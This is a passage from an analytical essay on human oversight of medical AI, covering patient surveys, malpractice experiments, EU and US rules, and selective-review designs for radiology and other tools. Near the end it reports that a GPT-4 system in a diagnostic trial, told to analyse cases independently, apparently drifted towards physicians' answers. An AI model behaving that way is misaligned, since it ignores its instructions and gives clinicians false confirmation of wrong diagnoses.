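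If the effects add up, an AI at the level of a general practitioner would score 0.375 with a clinician present, and an AI better than any specialist would score 0.325 without one. On average, people would therefore slightly prefer the worse AI with a clinician. If that AI were worse than a general practitioner, they would prefer the excellent AI alone by a wide margin. These scores are rough, because Bracic and colleagues did not estimate the effects of particular combinations. A clinician might matter less to people when the AI is excellent, in which case adding the effects overstates the clinician's value.

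The experiment also doesn't establish what people valued about having the clinician there. Bracic and colleagues use her presence to stand in for oversight by a human in the loop, but they told respondents only that she was present, not that she would look at the rash, check the AI's diagnosis or be able to reject it. Some people may have wanted her to catch errors, while others may have wanted someone to answer questions, prescribe a cream or tell them kindly that they had scabies. When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, about 23% mentioned the clinician and 26% the AI's performance. The clinician's effect might well have been smaller if the researchers had described her as working in another building, able to overrule the AI but not meeting the patient.

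Institutional approval mattered less to people than a clinician's presence, but it costs much less per patient. FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each added 0.111, about 60% as much as a clinician's presence, and local certification added 0.078. These checks cost money and have to be repeated when the software changes, but they take no time from a consultation. If the effects add up, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification together would reassure patients more than a clinician would, though the experiment did not test this. Certification also doesn't replace a clinician's ability to notice details such as a patient's rash starting the day after she changed her medication.

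Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for a clinician is awkward for anyone who hopes AI will bring care to places without doctors. Patients there may never get the choice the experiment offered. For them, the relevant comparison is between an AI alone and no diagnosis, which the experiment didn't test because every visit included a diagnosis.

### What the power to override buys

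Clinicians, rather than patients, operate medical AI. The best-known evidence on how override affects the person using an algorithm comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Once people learn that an algorithm makes mistakes, they are prone to algorithm aversion, which means giving its advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

Participants in these experiments predicted how well students had done on a standardised test, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was imperfect. Participants who could adjust the model's predictions were considerably more likely to use it than those who had to accept them unchanged, and they made better predictions as a result. Those who could move a prediction by only a couple of points chose the model about as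 readily as those with more freedom.

This suggests a benefit of override that a count of corrected errors would miss. Suppose doctors working alone are wrong in 10% of cases and an AI is wrong in 5%. Doctors who use the AI and can overrule it are wrong in 6%, because their vetoes do slightly more harm than good. By the break-even test, the hospital should abolish the veto. But suppose only 40% of doctors would use the AI without a veto and 80% would use it with one. The hospital's overall error rate would be 8% without the veto (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10%) and 6.8% with it (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10%), because the wider use of the AI would prevent more errors than the vetoes would add.

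These percentages are invented, and the argument works only where doctors can decline to use the AI. If a hospital builds the software into its queue, as with the clot alerts, letting doctors override it doesn't increase its use. Being free to disagree may also not be enough to keep doctors using the AI. Emergency physicians could ignore SHAKED's advice whenever they liked, but they used it less and less.

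Medicine also leaves less room for small adjustments than predicting test scores does. A doctor can trim a recommended dose by a tenth, but a radiologist who changes "clot" to "no clot" has replaced the answer. In the experiments, tight limits on adjustment kept people from making the model's predictions much worse. A veto over a diagnosis has no such limit, so while it helps win doctors over, it could also lead to many more false overrides.

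If people are content with control that barely affects the result, a hospital could satisfy its clinicians with an override that does almost nothing. Participants who could adjust the model were also happier with the process and thought better of the model. A clinician's satisfaction with her power to override is therefore poor evidence that overriding has much effect, and the same is presumably true of a patient's satisfaction.

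### When the doctor uses it

The polls are all about doctors having the power to override AI. A patient panel reported by the Medical Protection Society, a British organisation that provides doctors with legal protection, considered what happens when a doctor uses that power. Its members lost confidence when a clinician disagreed with the AI, and they asked what the AI was for in that case.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that override reassures patients. A patient feels safer when she hears that a doctor can correct the machine. But once the doctor has corrected it, she has two opinions about her own body and no way to judge between them. Either the hospital has been using a machine that makes mistakes, or her doctor is about to make one. Her reaction is understandable, though a panel discussion among a few people cannot show how many patients would share it.

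Hospitals can avoid the problem by not telling patients about disagreements, and few patients would find out. But that seems to go against the wishes of the four in five Americans who want to know when AI analyses their scans. If radiologists and software disagreed as often as in the embolism study, a hospital that told every patient the software's answer would have about 330 conversations about disagreements for every 10,000 scans, each taking a clinician's time. Some of those patients would probably ask for another scan or a second radiologist. Neither the 56% nor the 0.184 includes the effects of these conversations and requests.

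The panel's question has a fair answer for the clot software. A doctor who overrules it on one scan in thirty may still have found clots sooner, or missed fewer, because of its help with the other twenty-nine. The answer gets weaker as disagreements become more common. Patients and the hospital's finance director would be right to have doubts about an AI that doctors overruled half the time.

It might also help if doctors gave patients a specific reason for disagreeing with the AI, such as "The computer flagged this, but you moved during the scan and the picture is blurred." A patient can understand that reason and partly check it. If the doctor says only "I don't agree," the patient has to take the doctor's side on trust, and she may not do so if she has read that AI now outperforms doctors.

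### Questions without a price

None of the surveys described here told people how much time human review would add or how many errors it might cause. Gallup asked whether a doctor should be able to override the AI, Pew asked whether a human should do a final review, and Sermo asked who should have final authority. Bracic and colleagues made people choose between desirable features, but told them that all the visits cost the same, and the visits did not differ in waiting time. Surveys that tell people about the drawbacks of override are hard to find.

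The more serious omission is that none of these polls asked people whether they would want a human review if the reviewer might add more errors than she removed, which may happen when the AI is already very accurate. Most people who ask for a review surely expect it to make the diagnosis more accurate. In the Pew survey, only 29% of adults thought AI would improve the accuracy of diagnoses, while 24% thought it would make accuracy worse and 31% were not sure. A doctor's review is an obvious precaution for people who doubt that AI would improve accuracy.

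Some people might still say yes, and they could have good reasons. They may dread a missed disease much more than a false alarm, so review could be worth having even though it adds errors. Or they may want a person to explain the diagnosis and take responsibility for it. In the Pew survey, 47% expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to improve. Error rates don't measure that relationship. A hospital should count preserving it as a benefit, but should not present a patient's wish to keep it as evidence that review makes her safer.

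A conjoint experiment could measure what people would give up for a clinician's review without much difficulty. Researchers would keep the clinician but specify what she does, and add two features to each visit: the wait for a result, and the number of wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients after any review. If her review added 0.18 to the chance that people chose a visit, and each extra day of waiting took away 0.06, people would accept about three days' delay for it. It could also include a clinician who reviews only the doubtful cases. If patients valued her nearly as much as one who reviews everything, hospitals could save most of the review time with little loss of trust.

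Even that experiment would leave out other patients, who bear much of the burden of these reviews. A respondent who asks for a doctor to check her own scan waits a few extra minutes at most. When every patient gets the same check, the radiologist reads fewer scans an hour, and at a busy hospital even a small slowdown can make everyone in the queue wait much longer. Each patient therefore has reason to want a review of her own scan, but she might still vote against requiring one for every patient at the hospital.

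## Who is blamed when a clinician overrules the AI or follows it

A doctor who considers overruling an AI has to think about her own position as well as the patient's. If the patient comes to harm and sues, the AI's answer will probably be in the record next to hers, and a court will compare the two with the benefit of hindsight. Her choice leads to one of four outcomes:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
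|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The patient usually does well, and she runs little legal risk | The error reaches the patient, who may sue her for not catching it |
| She overrules it | She has made a false override, and the AI's correct answer is evidence against her | She has prevented an error and runs little legal risk |

The patient bears the physical risk of a wrong final decision, and the clinician and her employer bear most of the legal risk. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law generally holds physicians responsible for negligence even when they used AI, while vendors have limited exposure.

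A patient whose doctor rightly ignored a false alert has nothing to sue over and may never hear about it, so courts mostly see the overrides that went wrong. If courts also treat wrongly overruling the AI more harshly than wrongly following it, doctors have a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient's health.

### What mock jurors decide

There are too few real verdicts to show whether courts do this. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, says he has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

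*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed answers from 1,356 US adults, after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor who consulted a hospital's AI on the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

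Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany with answers collected in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judges appoint. Arranged by the dose the patient received, the average ratings were:

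| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The published figure of 60.07 for one group of physicians is evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

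In 2020, matching the AI's recommendation added 1.22 points to the rating of either dose, while choosing the standard dose over the unusual one added only 0.68. Participants gave the AI's recommendation more weight than customary practice, the traditional basis of malpractice law. A doctor whose AI recommended the standard dose was much better off accepting it, because rejecting it meant departing from both the AI and customary practice. If the AI recommended the unusual dose, she gained nothing by choosing the standard one instead.

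The American ratings show the same pattern three years later, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The effect has kept its direction but is now modest, although Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original finding has held up over time. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the two studies also worded the question differently.

Neither experiment included expert witnesses. Their absence probably matters most for the unusual dose, which was five times the standard one, because in a real trial the patient's lawyer would find an oncologist to testify to that. These ratings don't refute Anderson's warning that a physician who follows an AI's advice to depart from the standard of care may be in legal jeopardy.

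### Missing what the AI found

A study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, came closer to asking for a verdict. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it, more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants read one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and in the other four the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it, with some participants also learning its error rate. The results for the brain bleed included:

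| Version | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient in the chest case when the AI had found the cancer.

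Compared with using no AI, the radiologist's defence was about 17 percentage points weaker when the AI had found the bleed she missed and about 6 points stronger when the AI had missed it too. On these figures, if the AI flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds she missed, she would lose a larger share of her lawsuits than without AI. She might still face fewer lawsuits, because the AI's alerts should help her miss fewer bleeds.

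Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure how often their software is wrong, although a low error rate might help the patient's lawyer.

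When the radiologist reads the scan also affects whether jurors blame her. The same research group gave 282 people the brain-bleed case with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to blame the radiologist who read the scan once, but the preprint's figures give 41%.

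The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading made no difference to the patient. Jurors rewarded her for taking more care, or perhaps for forming her own opinion before the software could influence it. A second look may well catch some errors, but hospitals that adopt double reading to protect themselves in court give up the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Agreeing because it is safer

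Liability can lead a clinician to accept advice she thinks is second-best, because agreeing is legally safer for her. This deference differs from automation bias because she has noticed the problem and follows the AI anyway, so training her to recognise the AI's mistakes won't help.

The mock verdicts give a rough idea of when deference would pay. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments, and either would do equal harm if it was the wrong one. Suppose also that she would lose 73% of lawsuits after overruling correct advice and 50% after following wrong advice. These figures come from the brain-bleed case, so they are only illustrative here. If *q* is the probability that the AI is right, following it is safer for her when

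0.73*q* > 0.50(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 41%. The patient would be better off with her own choice whenever *q* is below 50%. Between 41% and 50%, she protects herself by giving a treatment that she thinks is probably wrong.

That range is narrow. If she thinks the AI has only a 20% chance of being right, she has about a 15% chance of making a wrong decision and losing a lawsuit over it if she overrules the AI, and a 40% chance if she follows it. Following it would then be safer only if juries punished wrong overrides more than four times as often as wrong agreements, and no experiment has found a difference that large. Alexander Stremitzer, a co-author of both dose experiments, similarly advises doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* to accept the AI's recommendation when in doubt, but not when they have a strong opinion that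 it is wrong.

The range could be wider in practice. The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to sue in both cases, but the patient panel lost confidence in doctors who disagreed with the AI, and patients who react that way may be more likely to sue. Doctors may also practise defensively because they overestimate the risk of a jury finding against them.

Radiologists are mainly under pressure to agree with the AI's alerts, because a missed bleed can lead to a large lawsuit, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits will accept more alerts, but she has no similar reason to accept a "no bleed" answer that she doubts. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that this caution leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

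Accepting a false alarm can do worse harm than that. The stroke patient in the double-reading experiment received a clot-dissolving drug because the radiologist saw no bleeding. If the radiologist had accepted a false "bleed" alert on another patient with a blocked artery, doctors would probably have withheld the drug, and that patient might have suffered permanent damage. That patient could also sue, but would have trouble proving that the drug would have worked.

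Deference doesn't always hurt patients, however. In the earlier break-even example, letting the radiologist dismiss alerts did more harm than good if fewer than a quarter of the alerts were false. With software that good, fear of a lawsuit might prevent a harmful override. But the fear depends on juries, so it would be just as strong with software whose alerts were mostly false, unless the jurors learned its error rate.

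### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal liability for software they can't control, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

One example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups, because nobody has told her what data the developer trained it on. Its recommendation may also make her doubt her own judgement. Guidance for the NHS in England says that a professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

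A harmed patient could in theory sue the developer, but under English law would have to identify a defect in opaque software and prove that it caused the harm. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, does not appear to cover software sold without hardware. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a British legal taskforce takes a similar view. The product rules would cover an AI built into a smart fridge but not a standalone program.

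Suing the clinician is easier than suing the developer and requires less evidence. Her employer is liable for her negligence and has the money to pay, but the patient first has to show that she was at fault. If she or her employer then tries to recover part of the cost from the developer, they face the same difficulties the patient would have faced, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

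*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper, argues that who gets the blame matters even if the employer pays, because a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally, and developers who never pay have little incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires. The first point is hard to dispute. The second understates the power of hospitals, which can refuse to buy a product or insist that the vendor share the cost of claims, though a large hospital group has more power to do this than a small clinic.

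The public seems inclined to blame clinicians as well. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because they assumed physicians controlled how the technology was used. The power to override strengthens that assumption, so a hospital that advertises this power to reassure patients also encourages future jurors to blame physicians.

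On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the association wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. If the law protected only doctors who rejected the AI, overruling it would become the legally safe choice even when the AI was probably right. Vendor liability would only partly correct this, because software that is wrong in 1% of cases may be working as promised and so may not count as defective.

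### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output "in any particular situation".

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone review every case, so a hospital could satisfy that requirement with a reviewer who looks only at doubtful scans. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to decide whether a reviewer with ten seconds for each scan has the necessary support. Article 14 also doesn't protect clinicians from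 being sued for overriding the system.

These rules are not yet in force for medical devices because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. The date applies to devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

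Devices already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although special rules cover systems meant for public authorities. Clot-detection software sold in 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years. The European Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where existing device law already gives equal or better protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Some of the Act's requirements will then apply to devices only in part, possibly including Article 14.

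### The American test of independent review

In the US, whether the FDA regulates medical AI software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device. To be excluded, it must let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images can't be excluded, so the clot software is a device even if radiologists can easily overrule it.

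A doctor can follow the reasoning behind a program's antibiotic recommendation, and disagree with it, if the program shows the test results and guideline it used, but not if it gives only a drug and a score from a model that nobody can interpret. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well they have tested it. The agency relaxed another part of its policy in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against certain software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

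The logic is that a regulator has less need to check the software if a doctor can. But the test depends on what the software allows her to do, and a doctor with two minutes per patient may never open the explanation. In that case neither she nor the FDA has checked the recommendation. Vendors also have a reason to sell their products as advice. Lawton and colleagues note that software marketed as support for clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than diagnostic software. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, suggests a division of liability in which the developer is responsible for an autonomous tool and the clinician for an assistive one. Under that division, calling a product assistive would also protect the vendor from lawsuits.

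### Signing denials in batches

The clearest example of nominal oversight comes from health insurance. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system to compare claims with a list of approved tests and procedures for each diagnosis. The system passed mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the system as simple software for processing routine claims.

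At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A doctor signed every decision, so on paper the company had a human in the loop, but nobody can assess a patient's medical needs that quickly.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses this kind of review more directly than a general right of override does. An insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

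Batch signing would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a signature doesn't show how long the review took. To enforce the duty, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent on each case and which documents they opened. The share of denials overturned on appeal would also help, though many patients never appeal.

### Why keep someone answerable

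Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that a clinician should remain accountable even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their view that identifying a disease is only part of the work. A doctor and patient also have to decide which risks to accept, and that choice may have no correct answer.

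Patients often differ from those in clinical trials, or want something that the trials didn't measure. A frail patient may prefer not to take a drug that would probably extend her life but make her too dizzy to leave the house. Parsons and Rodman write that departing from the technically correct answer is good medicine in such cases, and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also think accountability improves the decision, because a doctor who has to answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

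This is a better argument for human control over treatment than over diagnosis. Whether a scan shows a clot has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the patient's wishes. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article that disputes even the case for human control over treatment. In it, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their coauthors argue that AI already outperforms physicians at prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. But their claim is about performance, and Parsons and Rodman would want someone to answer for the decision even if the AI performed better.

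The risk of being blamed can also distort a doctor's judgement. The mock trials suggest that a radiologist who expects to be held responsible for her decision may order a scan the patient doesn't need. Accountability helps patients only if the decisions that best protect the doctor from blame are also good for the patient.

The more basic objection is that it is unfair to hold a clinician responsible when she has no real power to disagree with the AI. She may have had neither the time nor the information to find the error. The threat of blame also does not protect patients in such cases, because it can prevent only errors that she is able to avoid. After a lawsuit, the hospital might replace her but give her successor the same software and number of cases.

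Parsons and Rodman accept part of this objection. They say that a clinician really owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision", which rules out the doctor who signs denials in batches. Their critics should also concede that a clinician who is liable for what she signs has a reason to refuse to sign without enough time, and that if enough of her colleagues do the same, the hospital will have to change their workload. Senior specialists may be able to insist on enough time, but a junior doctor probably can't.

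Holding someone answerable doesn't require giving a clinician a veto. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would let states license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the company would have a provider's relationship with the patient. The company would first get a two-year provisional licence, and could get a full one only if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That would settle whether courts should compare an AI with a reasonable clinician or with other AI systems, which Lawton and colleagues leave open.

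Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. Under the current version, a company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement if the state doesn't decide on its application within 90 days. An understaffed state agency could therefore approve an AI provider without examining it.

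## Ways to keep an override without checking every case

A hospital can keep a clinician's veto and still save time if clinicians review only the cases where they are likely to help. This approach, called selective review, depends on choosing the right cases.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a clinician

Most diagnostic software gives a score with each answer. A hospital can compare earlier patients' scores with their confirmed diagnoses to estimate how likely each new answer is to be wrong. If the estimated chance of error is below a threshold the hospital has set, the answer takes effect without review. Otherwise, it goes to a clinician.

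In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where to set such a threshold for pattern-recognition machines. Chow's rule compares the burden of referring a case with the harm of an error. If an error is 20 times as bad as having a clinician review the case, the AI should refer every case in which it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

That version of the rule leaves out the clinician's own mistakes. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being wrong on a particular case and *t* the minutes a review takes. Let *E* be the number of minutes of a clinician's time that the hospital would spend to prevent one error. As in the break-even formula, she catches a share *d* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct outputs. A review is worth its cost when

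*p* > (*f* + *t*/*E*) / (*d* + *f*)

The radiologist who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs might take two minutes per review. If the hospital would spend five hours of her time to prevent an error, she should review scans on which the software has more than a 4.3% chance of being wrong. If it would spend one hour, the threshold rises to 8.6%. If the hospital ignored her time, the threshold would fall to the break-even rate of 3.2%.

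Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 10,000 scans, and 60 of those errors are among the 1,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores.

| Scans reviewed | Hours | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 10,000 | 333 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| A random 1,000 | 33 | 6 | 20 | 114 |
| The least certain 1,000 | 33 | 36 | 19 | 83 |

Reviewing all 10,000 scans takes the radiologist 333 hours and adds 138 errors overall. Reviewing only the least certain tenth takes 33 hours and removes about 17, or one for every two hours of work. She does better with the same skill because 6% of the scans in that tenth have a wrong answer, well above her break-even rate. Only 0.44% of the other 9,000 do, so reviewing those as well would remove 24 errors and add 179.

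With these figures, review helps as long as the least certain tenth of outputs contains at least about a third of the software's errors, so the software doesn't have to be very good at recognising them. But the calculation assumes that the radiologist reads doubtful scans as well as any others, and a blurred image that makes the software uncertain may be hard for her to read too. If she wrongly overruled 4% of the correct outputs in this group instead of 2%, her review would add slightly more errors than it removed. On the other hand, she might be more alert when one answer in 17 is wrong than when one in 100 is.

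A hospital can also set different thresholds for different outputs, usually a lower one for "no clot" than for "clot". The MASAI trial routed mammograms by the software's estimate of cancer risk rather than by its uncertainty.

### Confident mistakes and new patients

In the example, 40 of the software's errors are on scans it scored as near certain, which no radiologist sees. An AI's certainty also cannot reflect facts it doesn't have, so reviewing only the cases it is uncertain about would miss the broken-leg cases, which are the best argument for override. A nurse or patient needs to be able to send a case to a clinician no matter how certain the AI is.

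Certainty scores can also become unreliable when the patients or equipment change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner or takes over a clinic with much older patients, and the error rate on the "certain" scans rises from 0.44% to 4%. Those 9,000 scans now contain 360 errors instead of 40. If the software's scores haven't changed, the radiologist still gets 1,000 scans to review, so she can't tell from her workload that anything is wrong. At this error rate, she ought to be reviewing the other 9,000 too.

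Random audits are the usual protection against both problems. The hospital might have the radiologist read a random 2% of the "certain" scans, which would be 180 scans and take her six hours. These would contain about one error before the change and about seven after it. She would miss some of the errors and wrongly dispute some correct answers, so her disagreements with the software would rise only from about four to about eight. A rise that small could be chance, so the hospital would have to ask specialists to settle the disagreements or wait for several rounds of audits.

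Reviewing a random sample corrects almost no errors and may add some, as the third row of the table shows. Hospitals do these audits to find out whether the arrangement is still safe, so they need a plan for what to do if it isn't.

### When a radiologist's time costs more

A threshold for sending cases to a radiologist that suits a quiet morning may be wrong on a night when one radiologist covers three hospitals. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts to the value of human time without retraining. For each case, it chooses whether to ask a human, what to show her about the AI's prediction, and how to combine her answer with the AI's. The final answer can therefore come from the AI, the radiologist or both.

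The method adds the error of the final answer to the cost of a human's time, if the case goes to one. It learns from records of earlier cases to predict the error from each choice. The hospital can then enter a new cost, and the method recalculates the best choices from the same predictions.

Suppose the predicted loss on a scan is 0.10 for the AI alone and 0.06 for the AI and radiologist together. If using the radiologist's time adds 0.01, the total with her review is 0.07, so the method should send her the scan. If it adds 0.05, the total is 0.11 and the AI's answer should stand. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same scan could get a human review in the morning and none on a busy night. A patient might object to that, though a fixed rule would make other patients wait longer on such a night.

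The "impressionable minds" in the title belong to clinicians, whose answers depend on what the system shows them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and others in which people could do better if they were told that the AI had deferred a case to them but were not shown its prediction. Hiding the prediction keeps the human's opinion independent, which avoids the correlation neglect described earlier. Gao and colleagues also cite evidence that changing the displayed confidence score alters people's judgements. A hospital could in principle improve accuracy by displaying a false score, but clinicians who discovered this would have good reason to stop trusting the scores.

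Gao and colleagues tested the method on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, on a classification task with simulated human responses, and on predictions of house prices. They report that it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tried. Its guarantee depends on having enough past data about each way of presenting the AI's output, which few hospitals are likely to have collected. The cost term in the formula varies with the case but not with what the radiologist sees, although one study they cite found that presentation affects how long people take.

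### Whether the AI should answer first or second

For cases that do go to a clinician, the hospital still has to decide whether she should see the AI's answer before forming her own. *From Tool to Teammate* tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps without knowing where each answer came from.

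Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%. Those who answered on their own first averaged 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine percentage points higher than the other group. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688, but that difference could also be due to chance.

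The AI alone did not score significantly differently from either group. The preprint gives the AI's score as 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the question of who should answer first is still relevant.

The researchers in the trial had also told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not and that its diagnoses moved towards the physician's. A better model would not necessarily solve this problem with second opinions. The researchers noticed it only while running the trial, so they treated their follow-up analysis as exploratory.

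An AI that drifts towards a physician's diagnosis is least useful when she is wrong. She may take its agreement as confirmation even though it has partly copied her. The likely cause is that the AI received the case and her answers in the same message, with only an instruction to keep them apart. Software could easily remove this cause by giving the AI the case alone and saving its diagnosis before showing it hers. A hospital could also use the two independent diagnoses to decide which cases need a third opinion, though it would have to pay for her full working time on every case.

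### Limits that the clinician sets in advance

A clinician can also exercise much of her control before the AI makes decisions. Someone with type 2 diabetes who starts long-acting insulin may need many small dose changes, each based on recent blood sugar readings. With UpDoc, an AI system for managing insulin, the clinician sets the limits and the software adjusts the dose within them. She might specify a target for morning blood sugar, the size of each increase, a maximum dose, and a low reading at which the software must stop and contact the clinic.

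If a clinician would otherwise spend two minutes on each of 20 dose changes, setting the limits in ten minutes saves her half an hour. In a randomised trial that Stanford researchers published in 2023, a voice assistant adjusted insulin in this way for half of 32 patients. Those patients took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while most of the others had not reached it after eight weeks. The trial was too small to show how often such a system would make a rare but dangerous mistake.

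Limits work well for insulin because the clinician knows in advance which doses would be dangerous and a home meter soon shows the effect of each change. But they cannot protect a patient when a normally safe dose becomes too high because she has stopped eating. It is also hard to see what limits a radiologist could set on a "no clot" answer.

### Eye screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the retina, and many patients miss the yearly examination that would detect it. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

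In the trial behind the authorisation, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the rest. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software refers 87 of them and 81 of the others. A specialist examines 168 people instead of 1,000 and can overrule any referral. Nobody reviews the other 832 results, which include 13 missed cases.

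This leaves out the reviews that were most valuable for the clot software, where a wrong "no clot" answer could kill someone within days. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test may still find it in time, unless the software misses it again for the same reason. Patients who would otherwise have had no examination gain the most.

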